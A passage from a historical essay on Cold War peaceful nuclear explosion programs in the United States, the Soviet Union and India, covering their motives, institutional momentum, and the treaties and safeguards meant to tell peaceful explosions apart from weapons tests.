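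The American device tests could have helped weapons designers. Nine of the 16 were for low-fission digging explosives, and Livermore had told Eisenhower that it wanted low-fission weapons as well, so any lesson about getting more fusion from a small trigger could serve both. But the United States conducted 1,054 nuclear tests, and Norris and Cochran count only 27 of them, about 2.5 percent, as peaceful. With so many weapons tests, a laboratory had little need to hide a few more inside Plowshare. Plowshare also used the weapons program's tests. Its scientists needed an intense burst of neutrons to make very heavy elements, so they added their own experiments to eight or ten weapons tests (Nordyke gives both numbers).

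The Gnome shot of December 1961 raises a different suspicion because it left a large cavity in salt, and such cavities were then a subject of dispute in the test-ban talks. An explosion packed tightly into rock crushes the rock around it and sends out a strong seismic wave. In a large enough cavity, the hot gas expands before it reaches the walls and pushes on them more gently, so the wave is much weaker. Seismologists call this decoupling. According to the National Academies, calculations suggested that it could reduce the signal by a factor of 100 or more, which would make a 10-kt test look like a 0.1-kt test. Teller had already told Congress in June 1957 that the Soviet Union could muffle underground tests. American opponents of a ban took decoupling as proof that nobody could verify one, and the Soviet delegation dismissed the idea as an effort to prevent agreement.

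Gnome therefore produced data that mattered to a military dispute, but the dispute was not necessarily its purpose. It had several declared aims, including recovering heat and isotopes from the salt, and the United States invited observers from every UN member country, though the Soviet Union refused to send any. The United States later tested decoupling directly, without calling the work peaceful. In October 1964 it fired Salmon, a 5.3-kt explosion 828 m under Mississippi, and in December 1966 it fired Sterling, a 380-ton device, in the cavity Salmon had left.

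The Soviet Union tested decoupling within its PNE program. Norris and Cochran report that a shot at Azgir on 25 April 1975 explored this in a cavity left by an explosion in December 1971. They describe the cavity as full of water, which is puzzling, because water transmits a shock far better than air. Seismologists usually date the Azgir decoupling test to March 1976, so Norris and Cochran may have treated two shots as one. Either way, an explosion that the Soviet Union counted as peaceful bore directly on whether a country could cheat on a test ban.

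The three Mangyshlak explosions are harder to judge. Soviet engineers set them off in 1969 and 1970 in the desert east of the Caspian Sea, officially to make the ground sink and form reservoirs. Unconfirmed reports suggest that the real aim was to find a new site for weapons tests. All three were well above the usual 2 to 20 kt, which would suit either a trial of a weapons site or an attempt to collapse the ground over a wide area. Norris and Cochran list only five Soviet shots as large-scale excavation, two at the Semipalatinsk test site and three for canals. They also list eight PNEs whose purpose they could not establish, and judging by the order of the dates, these probably include the Mangyshlak shots. This leaves the official purpose in doubt but doesn't confirm the military one. The Soviet Union could also have looked for a test site without claiming to make reservoirs, since no treaty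 then limited where on its own territory it tested weapons underground.

### India's test of 1974

India is the clearest case of a government using a peaceful label for an explosion with military value. On 18 May 1974 its scientists set off a plutonium device, code-named Smiling Buddha, about 107 m under the desert at Pokhran, in Rajasthan. India announced a yield of 12 kt, though many outside estimates are lower. India's Atomic Energy Commission called it a peaceful nuclear explosion experiment. The stated purpose was to keep India up to date with the technology, especially for mining and earth moving. The government said it had no intention of making nuclear weapons.

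The explanation was not absurd in 1974. The Soviet program was still active, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that promotes and inspects civilian nuclear work, had been holding technical panels on PNEs in Vienna since 1970. Indian scientists took part, and in January 1975 Raja Ramanna, who had led the Pokhran team, and his colleague Rajagopala Chidambaram contributed a paper on their own explosion, much as American and Soviet scientists had done with theirs. The depth of the Indian explosion also fits an earth-moving experiment. At the announced yield, the scaled depth was about 52, slightly more than the 47 of the Soviet cratering shot Sary-Uzen.

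The peaceful label mattered because of where the plutonium came from. India had made it in CIRUS, a research reactor supplied by Canada that used heavy water from the United States, and had promised both countries to use their help only for peaceful purposes. A weapons test would plainly have broken that promise, but by calling the explosion peaceful, India could say it had kept its word. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 forbids countries without nuclear weapons to make nuclear explosives of any kind, but India had refused to sign it and so was not bound by it.

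Canada rejected this reasoning. Its prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, had warned Indira Gandhi in 1971 that Canada would reconsider its cooperation if India used Canadian help for any nuclear explosive. Canada suspended nuclear aid within days of the test and ended it in 1976. Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, said his country would not submit to nuclear blackmail. The first official American response was mild, but the test led to stricter American export law in 1978.

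Calling its nuclear test peaceful gave India a legal defense but did little to reassure other governments, which responded to what India could now do. In Asterisk, Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear policy at Longview Philanthropy, describes the test as a pivotal moment for efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The CIA soon listed ten more countries that might build them. Exporting countries drew up a "trigger list" of nuclear goods that they would sell only under IAEA inspection, and formed the London Club, which became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Membership of the Non-Proliferation Treaty rose from 46 countries to 91 by 1975.

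The experiment never led to an Indian mine or canal. India set off no other nuclear explosion until May 1998, when it tested several devices and called them weapons. The lack of civilian work supports the critics' view that the purpose was military from the start, but it doesn't prove it, as they claim, because India had other reasons to stop. The foreign reaction had harmed India, and by 1977 the United States had given up on PNEs.

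The strongest evidence came from Ramanna, who had led the work and knew what the device was. In October 1997 he told the Press Trust of India that the Pokhran test had been a bomb and was "not all that peaceful". But he was speaking 23 years later, when many Indians wanted their country to become an open nuclear power and an early bomb had become something to be proud of. His admission is convincing about the device but weaker evidence about what Indira Gandhi intended in 1974, since a government could want the ability to build a bomb without having decided to build an arsenal.

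### What the label gained each government

Calling an individual explosion peaceful gained the United States and the Soviet Union little. After the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, both could lawfully test weapons underground, and each did so hundreds of times. The treaty's rule on debris crossing borders also applied to peaceful explosions. If anything, the label made extra trouble for the AEC, which had to deal with private companies, local residents and foreign visitors, and faced proposals in test-ban talks that outsiders inspect the devices.

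The peaceful label mattered far more to a country that had no accepted right to test. India needed to explain why it had used Canadian help to make an explosion, and it could repeat what the superpowers had told everyone for years, that nuclear explosions had civilian uses. Gilinsky notes that countries without nuclear weapons insisted that Article V of the Non-Proliferation Treaty promise them a share of the benefits.

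Peaceful explosions could also be valuable during negotiations for a complete test ban, because each planned canal was a reason to leave an exception in the treaty. Teller and the General Advisory Committee made this argument in 1958.

If the programs existed mainly to protect weapons tests, governments should have supported them most when a ban seemed near and lost interest once the threat passed. Plowshare's beginning fits this pattern well, but its explosions continued for ten years after the 1963 treaty left underground weapons testing secure. The Soviet timing fits even worse. Nordyke presumes that Moscow's support for a comprehensive ban held back a Soviet program until the mid-1960s, and the first Soviet PNE came after the 1963 treaty, which allowed underground weapons tests. Something else must have kept both programs going for most of the time they ran.

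### What the archives can show about motive

The American archives show that Strauss and the Livermore scientists used peaceful explosions as an argument against a test ban, but they can't show how much these men believed in using the explosions to dig canals and harbors. Bromley Smith, who worked for Eisenhower's National Security Council, tried to explain the scientists' motives just after their visit in June 1957. He thought they had a professional interest in testing, but perhaps also "an unconscious desire to reduce the horror of nuclear weapons" that they had helped to create. One person could have both motives. Teller wanted to continue weapons tests and to blast a harbor in Alaska, and the minutes of his meetings would read much the same whichever he cared about more.

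A document in which officials privately called the peaceful projects worthless, but kept them for their effect on the test-ban debate, would come much closer to settling the matter. Gilinsky remembers a remark roughly like this, but nobody is known to have recorded it at the time. The sentence attributed to Strauss would be weaker evidence even if the original were found, because an official can believe a project is useful and also hope it will improve public opinion.

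The Soviet and Indian records are thinner. The stated purposes of the Soviet explosions come largely from a list published in 1996 by the Russian atomic energy and defense ministries, which inherited the weapons program. A one-line entry in such a list isn't enough to establish what the Mangyshlak shots were for. In India, Gandhi made the decision with a handful of advisers who wrote very little down, so historians depend mostly on what the participants chose to say afterward.

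## The case that institutions kept the programs alive

The institutional explanation is that once a program exists, people's jobs, budgets, contracts and reputations depend on it. They may believe in the work completely and still be badly placed to decide when it should stop. This could keep a program going even if its economics were poor and nobody was deceiving anyone. Kaufman's *Project Plowshare* draws on nearly two dozen archives in three countries, and one reviewer called it "a tale of atomic bureaucracy". Findlay (1990) used the word "fiasco" in the subtitle of *Nuclear dynamite*. If that description is right, something other than results must explain why the fiasco lasted three decades.

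### Promoter and safety judge

Congress created the AEC in 1946 and, as Kaufman describes, told it to put nuclear weapons first while also encouraging peaceful uses of the atom. The AEC's budget requests, including those for Plowshare, went first to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw only nuclear programs, and then to the committees that handled general government spending.

When private companies joined Plowshare experiments, the AEC used contracts to pass much of the financial risk to them, but Pell notes that the agency kept responsibility for all aspects of radiation safety. The agency that wanted an explosion therefore also decided whether it was safe. Distillations' *We're Going to Work Miracles* (2024) quotes AEC officials who agreed that they should try to reduce the radiation hazards of peaceful explosions but were also willing to accept "some additional risk to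 the health and safety of the public".

But the AEC's double role as promoter and regulator did not always help Plowshare. In September 1969 the AEC and Austral Oil fired Rulison, a 40-kt gas experiment in Colorado. According to Distillations, Plowshare officials declared the gas safe for use in homes, but Pell writes that the AEC would not let Austral sell it. If both accounts are right, the agency's promoters and regulators disagreed, and the regulators prevailed. An agency determined to save the program above all else would have approved the gas, because the companies had joined to sell it. In 1975 a separate Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over the AEC's safety work, and it also refused to allow the sale of gas from the last experiment, Rio Blanco, so separating regulation from promotion made no difference on this point.

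### Why the laboratories wanted it

Livermore had more at stake than the AEC. The government had founded it in 1952 as a second weapons laboratory to compete with Los Alamos, and it had to win its own projects. *Pernicious Ideas in World Politics* (Barletta, 2001) reports that Livermore won approval for three large projects in 1957: work on the Polaris missile, a nuclear-powered ramjet for unmanned aircraft, and Plowshare. By 1958 the lab had 3,000 employees and an annual budget of $55 million.

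Then the test moratorium began, and Livermore's designers couldn't test anything. A Livermore publication quoted by Barletta says that "keeping the Lab viable" was perhaps Teller's greatest challenge as director, and that the staff drew up plans for Plowshare in this period. A secret government history describes the same people as "fighting desperately for future nuclear device testing", whether under Plowshare, in deep space or by any other route. Critics who think Plowshare protected weapons work can also cite this description. The staff never had to choose between saving the weapons designs and saving their own jobs, because tests would have done both.

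Weapons laboratories routinely looked for customers. At a 1994 workshop, many former weapons designers said that much of their job had been selling, by which they meant persuading the military and the government that they needed the laboratories' designs. Through Plowshare, Livermore sought civilian customers too. Its scientists proposed sites for nuclear excavation in at least twenty countries, and a 1970 symposium in Las Vegas attracted eighteen foreign companies. But not every idea came from the laboratory. In 1957, Richfield Oil developed its own proposal for recovering oil from Canadian tar sands.

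Plowshare may also have helped Livermore recruit. Distillations describes a growing number of physicists who felt uneasy about building bombs and wondered whether the same explosives could do some good. From 1961, two Livermore scientists taught courses on peaceful explosions to University of California students, and the courses grew into a textbook that Teller and three colleagues published in 1968. The courses are evidence that the laboratory tried to interest young scientists, but they don't show how many it hired. By 1970 the IAEA had compiled a bibliography of 1,759 works on peaceful explosions, enough for a small academic field in which people could build careers.

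### Every shot an experiment

Plowshare officials presented their shots as experiments, so a shot that went wrong could still be called a success. Gnome sent a radioactive cloud toward its invited guests, yet Nordyke calls it a technical success because it produced so much data. Sedan followed seven months later, partly to save face, according to Distillations. Johnson took Sedan's unexpectedly high cloud as a reason for more full-scale shots.

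The gas experiments followed the same course. Gasbuggy released gas that contained too much tritium to sell, so designers developed an explosive that produced less tritium. They used three of these explosives at Rio Blanco, but the three zones of broken rock failed to connect, and the top zone contained no gas. Project Ketch, the proposed gas store in Pennsylvania, was also only a feasibility test, and neither the AEC nor its partner, Columbia Gas, committed to using the store afterward. A local newspaper reported that the project would employ two to four men if it succeeded.

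Outsiders usually had to decide when a Plowshare idea had failed, which makes the program suspicious even though engineers do learn from failed trials and the amount of tritium did fall. A presidential commission gave up on nuclear excavation for the canal. Columbia Gas withdrew from Ketch in 1968, after local opponents had collected 4,600 signatures. The companies in the gas experiments eventually lost interest. They had paid most of the cost of the last two experiments and had no income from the gas, while the laboratory got data from every shot.

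Companies could become advocates for a while, though. In 1970, more than two years after Gasbuggy, the director of exploration at El Paso Natural Gas, which never sold any of the Gasbuggy gas, was still arguing that a growing population would "require continued modification of our environment".

### Harbors, canals, gas

Plowshare's main application changed every few years. The Alaskan harbor, Project Chariot, came first. After the AEC shelved it in 1962, almost all excavation research went toward a sea-level canal in Central America. Congress authorized $17.5 million for a canal study in September 1964. In December 1970, the study commission advised against making decisions about a canal in the expectation that nuclear excavation would be available. By then Plowshare had turned to natural gas. Its many smaller ideas included Project Carryall, which would have used 22 nuclear explosions to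 cut a road through California's Bristol Mountains, and Project Moses, which would have released frozen water on the moon for astronauts.

Distillations argues that Plowshare's supporters asked which problems a big enough nuclear explosion could solve, but never whether an explosion was the best solution. Supporters did look for problems to fit the explosions, but the program's leaders did not invent each new purpose when the last one failed. The 1957 symposium at Livermore had already covered both excavation and petroleum recovery, and Gasbuggy took place three years before the canal commission reported. Companies also influenced which uses were tested. Plowshare scientists studied gas production, oil shale, copper mining and underground storage, and Nordyke says that only gas production found enough industrial support to reach field experiments.

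Looking for uses can also turn up good ones. Soviet engineers, for example, had not planned to seal runaway gas wells with nuclear explosions until the fire at Urtabulak gave them the opportunity.

### The Soviet ministries

Weapons designers ran Program No. 7 under Alexander Zakharenkov, a chief designer at the Chelyabinsk-70 weapons laboratory. An older laboratory, Arzamas-16, did most of the work at first by adapting military explosives. Chelyabinsk-70 later became the more active laboratory and designed devices for particular jobs. In November 1965 leading Soviet weapons scientists, including Andrei Sakharov, met to consider possible uses, and their ideas went as far as controlling asteroids and powering rockets in deep space.

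Most of the customers were outside the Ministry of Medium Machine Building, the weapons ministry. Within five years about ten ministries were taking part. The table below regroups Nordyke's figures to show who sponsored the 122 explosions.

| Sponsor | Explosions | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Geology | 39 | Seismic surveys |
| Gas industry | 30 | Storage cavities (25), gas-well fires (5) |
| Medium Machine Building | 25 | Heavy elements (13), reservoirs (5), canal (3), cavity technology (3), decoupling (1) |
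| Oil and gas industry | 12 | Oil production |
| Geology and gas industry | 9 | Gas production |
| Medium Machine Building and non-ferrous metals | 2 | Dams |
| Mineral fertilizer | 2 | Breaking ore |
| Oil refining and chemicals | 2 | Waste disposal |
| Coal industry | 1 | Preventing gas bursts |

The two widespread uses, seismic surveys and storage, had civilian sponsors. The weapons ministry commissioned about a fifth of the explosions for itself, mostly for digging and making heavy elements, and these achieved the least. This is roughly what we would expect if institutional momentum drove the ministry's own projects and practical needs drove most of the rest. The comparison is a little unfair to the ministry, because someone had to fund early trials before any customer would come forward.

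Rivalry with the Americans may have mattered too. Soviet water agencies wanted a 112-km canal to bring water from the Pechora River, which flows north to the Arctic, into the Volga basin. PNE scientists offered to dig the central 65 km with several hundred nuclear explosives. Nordyke suspects they were competing with American plans for Central America. The state planning agency approved the canal in 1969.

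The Soviet institutions also had less to fear from local people, who knew very little about the explosions. A few newspaper articles in the early 1970s described the program's general aims without giving locations or results. The Associated Press' *Soviets Carry Out Nuclear Explosion* reports that as late as October 1987, the official news agency Tass announced an explosion in Kazakhstan "in the interests of the national economy" and gave no other details of its purpose. In *Soviet Building Projects Used 116 Nuclear Blasts* (Lally, 1994), Boris Golubov, a Russian scientist who led an inquiry into the explosions, said the authorities "never studied the long-term effects". "Never" is probably too strong, since somebody monitored the groundwater at the waste wells. Lally's article also puts the largest explosion at 165 times the power of the Hiroshima bomb, when it was about nine times as powerful.

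American officials tried secrecy as well. The AEC and Columbia Gas swore Pennsylvania officials to silence and had planned Ketch for two and a half years when the *Pittsburgh Press* revealed it in February 1967. Residents could then organize against the project, and it ended within about eighteen months.

### Chetek

In 1991, three years after the last Soviet PNE, a Moscow company called International Chetek offered to destroy chemical, biological and nuclear waste with underground nuclear explosions. In *Entrepreneurs the World Can Do Without* (Los Angeles Times, 1991), a columnist described his unannounced visit to its office that November. One of Chetek's directors told him that a single explosion could dispose of up to 1,000 tons of waste, including nuclear warheads. The director said the company had no nuclear devices and would collect money from customers and pay the government to conduct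 the explosions.

Chetek had close ties to the ministry that built Soviet nuclear weapons. William Potter, a specialist on the Soviet Union at the Monterey Institute of International Studies, said Chetek employed a number of weapons designers or engineers, which the company denied. The Christian Science Monitor's *Have Bomb, Will Travel* reports that Chetek also offered explosions to raise oil and gas production, in the Soviet Union or abroad, while thousands of Soviet nuclear scientists were losing their jobs. It had nowhere to carry them out, because the Soviet government had banned nuclear explosions for a year and the presidents of Russia and Kazakhstan had closed both test sites. Chetek never carried out an explosion for a customer, although Nautilus' *How Nuclear Explosions Were Used to Save the Environment* reports that Russian scientists made further disposal proposals in later years.

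Both 1991 articles are opinion pieces by writers alarmed about the spread of nuclear expertise, but the basic facts fit the institutional explanation well. The state was running out of money, so people with ties to the weapons complex looked for new customers and offered them a new application. But Chetek would also have needed an exception to the testing ban, and weapons designers had their own reasons to want one.

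### What the institutional account predicts

If the benefits had sustained the programs, sponsors should have given up on nuclear explosives when the benefits didn't appear. If the programs existed to protect weapons work, support should have risen and fallen with the test-ban talks. If institutions kept the programs alive, they should have changed their purpose before giving up nuclear explosives, and survived long periods without firing any. Plowshare did both. Its staff planned through the three-year moratorium, and the program formally outlived its last explosion by as much as four years. In 1976 an official of the Energy Research and Development Administration, which had inherited the AEC's development work, still said only that breaking gas-bearing rock with nuclear explosives was not commercially attractive "at its present stage".

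But a laboratory's interest is not enough to save a project. Livermore had much the same reasons to keep the nuclear ramjet, which it had won in the same year as Plowshare, but the Pentagon canceled the ramjet in 1964 even though the engine had worked in ground tests. Plowshare lasted thirteen years longer, probably in part because it promised things that people outside the military wanted. If so, the hope of benefits helped keep the institutions' support.

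Conviction is also hard to separate from self-interest. Barletta compared two explanations, one based on bureaucratic interests and the other on a network of experts whose specialized knowledge gave them influence. He found that both helped explain the American origins of the idea and thought that weighing one against the other would take more research. Some later evidence favors conviction. When a BP well was leaking oil into the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, Nordyke called a nuclear explosion a logical last resort, according to The Moscow Times' *Should BP Nuke Its Leaking Well*. Plowshare had ended 33 years earlier, so he no longer had a program budget to protect.

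In Brazil, Barletta found, the idea of a peaceful explosive also allowed supporters and opponents of nuclear weapons to work on the same technology. In the early 1980s the air force had permission to develop peaceful explosives and used it to get money for uranium enrichment research. It also drilled a shaft at an Amazon base, apparently for a test, but the president refused to allow one.

The institutional account explains the programs' survival better than their end. Plowshare's explosions stopped in 1973, while the AEC was still intact, although the agency's breakup in 1975 may have hastened the program's formal end. Plowshare's patrons were already divided by 1973, and one member of the Joint Committee called Rio Blanco "an unnecessary waste of the nation's uranium". In the Soviet Union, the laboratories and sponsoring ministries had kept the program going for more than twenty years.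 They were still there when Mikhail Gorbachev's government extended its 1989 moratorium on weapons tests to peaceful explosions, but they could not get an exemption.

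## Whether a peaceful explosion could be told apart from a weapons test

An exemption for peaceful explosions is safe only if someone can verify that the exempted explosions are peaceful. During the test moratorium of 1958 to 1961, Teller told American officials that experts could distinguish peaceful explosives from weapons, and that any test ban should leave the peaceful ones legal. Soviet officials replied that nobody could tell the two apart without extremely intrusive inspection. Barletta, who reports both positions, thinks the Soviet officials were right. In May 1961 The Spectator, a British weekly, also asked what guarantee Khrushchev had that bombs exploded under the Alaskan coast were not military weapons.

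A rule allowing nuclear explosions only for peaceful uses could have worked if Teller was right, but if the Soviet officials were right, only a limit on the capability itself could have stopped weapons development.

### What an explosion reveals

Designers learn something from any explosion of a new device, even if they set up no instruments around it, because they can compare the actual yield with the one they calculated. If the fusion fuel at Chagan had failed to burn, for example, only the trigger would have gone off. The explosion would have been at least twenty times smaller, and seismographs in other countries would have recorded the difference.

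They can learn more from the debris. The mixture of isotopes left in the melted rock depends on how much of the fuel split, how much fused and how many neutrons were released, and chemists need very little of the rock to measure it. Nordyke reports that after Hutch, the last Plowshare test for making heavy elements, scientists recovered more than ten billion atoms of one isotope of fermium, which weigh about four trillionths of a gram. A laboratory that drilled into the site of a "peaceful" explosion could therefore check a new design in some detail. It would also have a good excuse to drill, because the engineers needed to know what the explosion had done to the rock.

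Outsiders are in a worse position, because they can measure the size of an explosion without learning what it was for. When debris from Chagan, the first Soviet PNE, drifted over Japan in January 1965, the United States mistook the explosion for a large weapons test that had accidentally vented, and asked Moscow to explain. The Soviets replied that the explosion had been deep underground and that very little had leaked. After several more exchanges, the two governments dropped the matter. Chagan was on the edge of a weapons test site, which made the mistake easier.

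Peaceful and military devices could differ somewhat. A gas-well explosive had to be slim and, unlike a warhead, had to leave little tritium. But Barletta points out that both kinds covered a similar range of yields and had to be rugged. The secret government history that describes Livermore's fight to keep testing says it would be "very simple to conduct weapons tests under the guise of Plowshare", and that people in the laboratories considered it "simply not proper" to admit this.

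However, designers learn far less from the fiftieth explosion of a proven device than from the first, so how much a peaceful explosion can serve as a weapons test depends largely on whether the device is new.

### Four ideas from 1958

Four possible safeguards were under discussion in 1958, as the nuclear powers prepared to negotiate a test ban. They differed mainly in how much they would have revealed about the device.

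The loosest arrangement was to allow any device as long as foreign observers watched the explosion. Observers could have confirmed the place, the time and the approximate yield. Their presence would also have made it hard to bury a secret second charge beside the declared one, or to test how military equipment withstood the blast. But they would have learned nothing about the inside of the device, so a laboratory could have used every harbor excavation to test a new warhead. The arrangement would have restricted the laboratories very little. They would have kept their design secrets, and Livermore could have gone on developing low-fission explosives.

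A stockpile of old devices would have dealt with that weakness. Each government would have handed over explosives of designs it had already tested, and an international body would have stored them and released them for approved projects. This would have stopped almost all testing of new designs, though firing an old device could still have shown whether its design remained reliable.

A stockpile filled in 1958 would have hurt mostly the peaceful projects, because it would have frozen their technology. Livermore began testing its low-fission digging explosives only in 1963, and the slim explosive for gas wells also came later. Without the low-fission explosives, planners would have had to dig with dirtier devices, which would have made Reines's old objection about radioactivity much harder to answer. The stockpile would also have had to be enormous. Barletta notes that American studies of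 five canal routes in 1960 called for between 185 and 925 explosives per route. Some international body would have had to guard hundreds of hydrogen bombs, and someone would have had to open them or rely on their labels to know that they were old.

One idea was for each side to use the other's devices. Livermore would have learned nothing about its own designs from an American harbor dug with Soviet explosives, but it would have learned something about Soviet designs, since the Americans could have measured the yield and collected the debris. The supplier could also have learned from the explosion by sending an untested device and finding out how large the crater was. And the AEC would have had to vouch for the safety of a sealed foreign bomb on American soil, with no way of knowing how much fission it would produce.

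The most far-reaching proposal was open inspection, in which each side would have let the other's scientists look inside the device before the explosion. Inspectors could then have recognized a warhead, or at least seen that a design was new, but they would also have seen some of the most closely guarded information either government had. Even a full inspection could not always have shown whether a device was peaceful. A new low-fission digging explosive was useful to canal builders, and it was also a step toward the low-fission weapons that Livermore had promised Eisenhower, so an inspector could have examined every part of it and still not have been able to call it one or the other. Inspection would not have stopped the country that set off the explosion from learning from it, and would have let the other country learn from it too.

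None of these ideas let a country develop better peaceful explosives without also learning things useful for weapons. Using the old stockpile came closest to separating peaceful work from weapons work, because it meant no longer trying to develop better explosives.

### From Geneva to Moscow

The test-ban talks opened in Geneva on 31 October 1958. In general, the Soviet Union wanted a quick commitment with as little inspection as possible, while the Western governments wanted inspectors on Soviet territory. The roles were reversed on peaceful explosions. Only the United States had plans for them, so the Soviet delegation asked to examine the American devices closely.

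The Americans gave way on 21 March 1961, two months after John F. Kennedy took office. *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (Jacobson and Stein, 1966), a history that draws on interviews with Eisenhower, Teller and many of the negotiators, describes their new offer on research explosions under the treaty. If only the United States conducted them, Soviet scientists could examine the American devices, and American scientists would get no such right in return. The chief American negotiator, Arthur Dean, said Kennedy would ask Congress to amend the Atomic Energy Act to allow this.

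Jacobson and Stein call this extraordinary. The government was offering to show its main enemy the insides of nuclear explosives and get nothing comparable in return. The 1961 offer suggests that Barletta goes a little too far, at least about the American side, in writing that mutual inspection of devices was politically inconceivable during the Cold War. However, nobody ever had to carry out the offer.

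The offer came too late to show whether disclosure would have worked. On the day Dean presented it, the Soviet delegate, Semen Tsarapkin, demanded that a three-part committee run the inspection system instead of the planned single administrator. He also complained that France was still testing. The Soviet position hardened from then on, and the American concessions had no effect.

That summer the AEC was preparing tunnels in Nevada, partly for peaceful explosions and partly for research on detecting underground tests. American negotiators tried to agree on safeguards to reassure Moscow that these shots would not help weapons development. They also offered to let Soviet or neutral experts tour the American test sites if the Soviet Union opened its own. Soviet officials called this "impractical", and on 1 September the Soviet Union resumed weapons testing.

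The Soviets had some reason to be suspicious of research shots. In 1961 American officials were discussing whether to begin with nuclear explosions for seismic research and postpone the decision on weapons tests, according to a paper published by the U.S. Department of State. So an explosion with a harmless purpose could have been a partial step out of the moratorium, whatever the scientists hoped to learn from it.

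The United States tried once more for an exemption. In August 1962 the Western governments proposed a treaty banning tests in the air, in space and under water. Their draft allowed peaceful explosions in those places if the original parties agreed or if the explosions followed rules set out in an annex. When negotiators met in Moscow in July 1963, the annex was only partly written. Jacobson and Stein report that it was still uncertain how much disclosure the United States would insist on and how much it would accept. The American government had therefore not settled this question, although its 1961 offer had seemed to settle it.

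The Soviet delegation refused any exemption for peaceful explosions, and Kennedy gave in, knowing that the AEC would object and that Plowshare would suffer. The negotiators added the words "or any other nuclear explosion" to the ban on weapons tests. Nobody would have to decide whether an explosion was peaceful, because the treaty banned all nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and let both countries go on testing weapons underground.

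### Yield limits in place of a distinction

The question came up again on 3 July 1974, when the two governments signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which bans underground weapons tests above 150 kt. Both countries had conducted many larger tests in the previous ten years, so the limit was a real restriction on new high-yield warheads. But it also created a loophole, because a government could have tested a 500-kt warhead under a proposed canal and called it a peaceful explosion.

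Closing the loophole took six rounds of talks over 18 months and led to the Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty, which the two governments signed on 28 May 1976. The U.S. Department of State's *Telegram 95986 From the Department of State to the Mission in Geneva*, a secret briefing for American allies that spring, explains the treaty's reasoning. The negotiators had tried hard to find a way to allow peaceful explosions above 150 kt without letting either side gain the military knowledge that the 1974 treaty was meant to deny, but they found none. They gave peaceful explosions the same limit as weapons tests because, in the department's words, "it has not been possible to distinguish" the technology of the two kinds of device.

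The treaties classify explosions by location. Any explosion at a declared weapons test site counts as a weapons test, whatever its purpose, and any explosion elsewhere must be for a peaceful application. An agreed statement adds that developing a nuclear explosive is not a peaceful application, and neither is an explosion that uses weapons-test facilities or instruments. A laboratory with a new explosive for digging would therefore have to test it at a weapons test site and count the explosion as a weapons test. The treaties thus formally rejected the idea that a new device could be peaceful in itself.

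Excavation needed a special rule, since engineers dig a canal by firing a row of charges almost at once. Instruments far away pick up the waves from such a group as one jumble and cannot reliably measure each explosion in it. One of the charges could be a 400-kt warhead. Under the treaty a group can have a total yield of up to 1,500 kt, but each charge in it must stay within 150 kt, and the other side has growing rights to check as the total rises:

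| Planned total yield | What the other side could do under the 1976 terms |
|---|---|
| Up to 100 kt | Use its own distant instruments and the data supplied to it |
| 100 to 150 kt | Send observers if both sides agreed they were needed, to confirm the geology |
| Group of 150 to 500 kt | Send observers by right and measure the yield of each explosion |
| Group of 500 to 1,500 kt | The same, and set up seismometers around the site to catch an undeclared explosion |

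Observers would measure yield by using electrical equipment close to the charge to track the shock wave through the rock. At a given distance, a stronger explosion produces a faster wave, so they could calculate the yield from the wave's speed. The country conducting an explosion of any size had to report its purpose, location, date, planned yield, depth and surrounding rock, and afterward its results. The State Department called the observers a breakthrough because the Soviet Union had never before accepted on-site observation on its territory.

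The Federation of American Scientists' copy of the *Protocol to the Treaty Between the United States of America* also sets a minimum scaled depth of 30, which puts a 150-kt charge at least 131 m down. The rule still permitted cratering, since Chagan left a crater at a scaled depth of about 42.

The yield limits constrained the canal builders more. Soviet engineers had considered firing as many as twenty charges at a time for the Pechora canal, with a total yield of up to 3,000 kt, twice the limit for a group. The design for the Alaskan harbor had included a 200-kt charge.

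This was a use rule of a sort, but a weak one. It did not stop a government from exploding a 100-kt device of new design in the countryside and calling it a gas project. Despite the ban on test instruments, designers could still have learned the yield from ordinary seismographs. Both sides could accept this because they could legally test the same device at their weapons sites. Cheating below 150 kt would have gained them almost nothing, so under the treaty it hardly mattered whether an explosion of that size was really peaceful.

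Nobody ever used the right to observe a peaceful explosion. According to the Arms Control Association's *Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty (PNET)*, the treaty came into force only on 11 December 1990, more than two years after the last Soviet PNE. By then the two governments had agreed on tighter thresholds, which let inspectors visit the site of a planned explosion above 35 kt and measure the yield of one above 50 kt. The 37.6-kt explosion that failed to close a runaway gas well in 1981 would have been large enough for a visit under these rules, but not under the 1976 terms. We don't know how well the arrangements would have worked, since nobody had to let foreign scientists set up equipment next to a live nuclear charge.

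### The superpowers change places

The compromise depended on weapons tests staying legal. When President Gerald Ford asked the Senate to approve both treaties in 1976, he said that controls on peaceful explosions would have to be consistent with a future ban on all weapons tests, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Editorial Note*. If a complete ban closed a laboratory's test site, a 5-kt peaceful explosion would become valuable because the laboratory could no longer learn the same things from weapons tests. Even exploding an old design would keep the staff in practice and show that a type of warhead still worked.

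This was the difficulty when negotiations on a complete ban began in 1977. The Soviet Union wanted to keep its PNE program, which was then in its busiest years. To win an exception, its negotiators made three offers about the devices to be used, and the United States refused all three. The argument became less urgent that November, when Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, offered to suspend peaceful explosions along with weapons tests.

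The two governments had swapped positions since 1958. In that year Soviet officials called peaceful explosions a cover for weapons tests, and as late as 1963 they refused to exempt them from the Limited Test Ban Treaty. But the Soviet Union carried out its own peaceful explosion, Chagan, in 1965, and in the spring of 1969 it proposed technical talks on the subject with the Americans. The two sides had met four times by January 1975. Nordyke describes Soviet scientists at these meetings cautiously revealing details of their first shots.

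The American position changed just as completely. In 1958 Teller and the AEC's advisers wanted any test restrictions to allow peaceful explosions. By 1977 Plowshare was over, and the United States had no projects of its own to protect. Gilinsky quotes the historian William Burr on what became basic American policy, that "explosive devices were the same as nuclear weapons". The United States had applied this view to other countries since signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty, when the AEC was still firing Plowshare shots.

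A good part of the dispute was political. The physics did not change between 1958 and 1977, but each government said that peaceful explosions were inseparable from weapons tests when the other wanted to conduct them, and looked for safeguards when it wanted to conduct them itself. Secrecy prevented the kind of inspection that would have exposed the crudest cheating, and the 1961 offer to lift some of that secrecy failed for reasons that had little to do with peaceful explosions.

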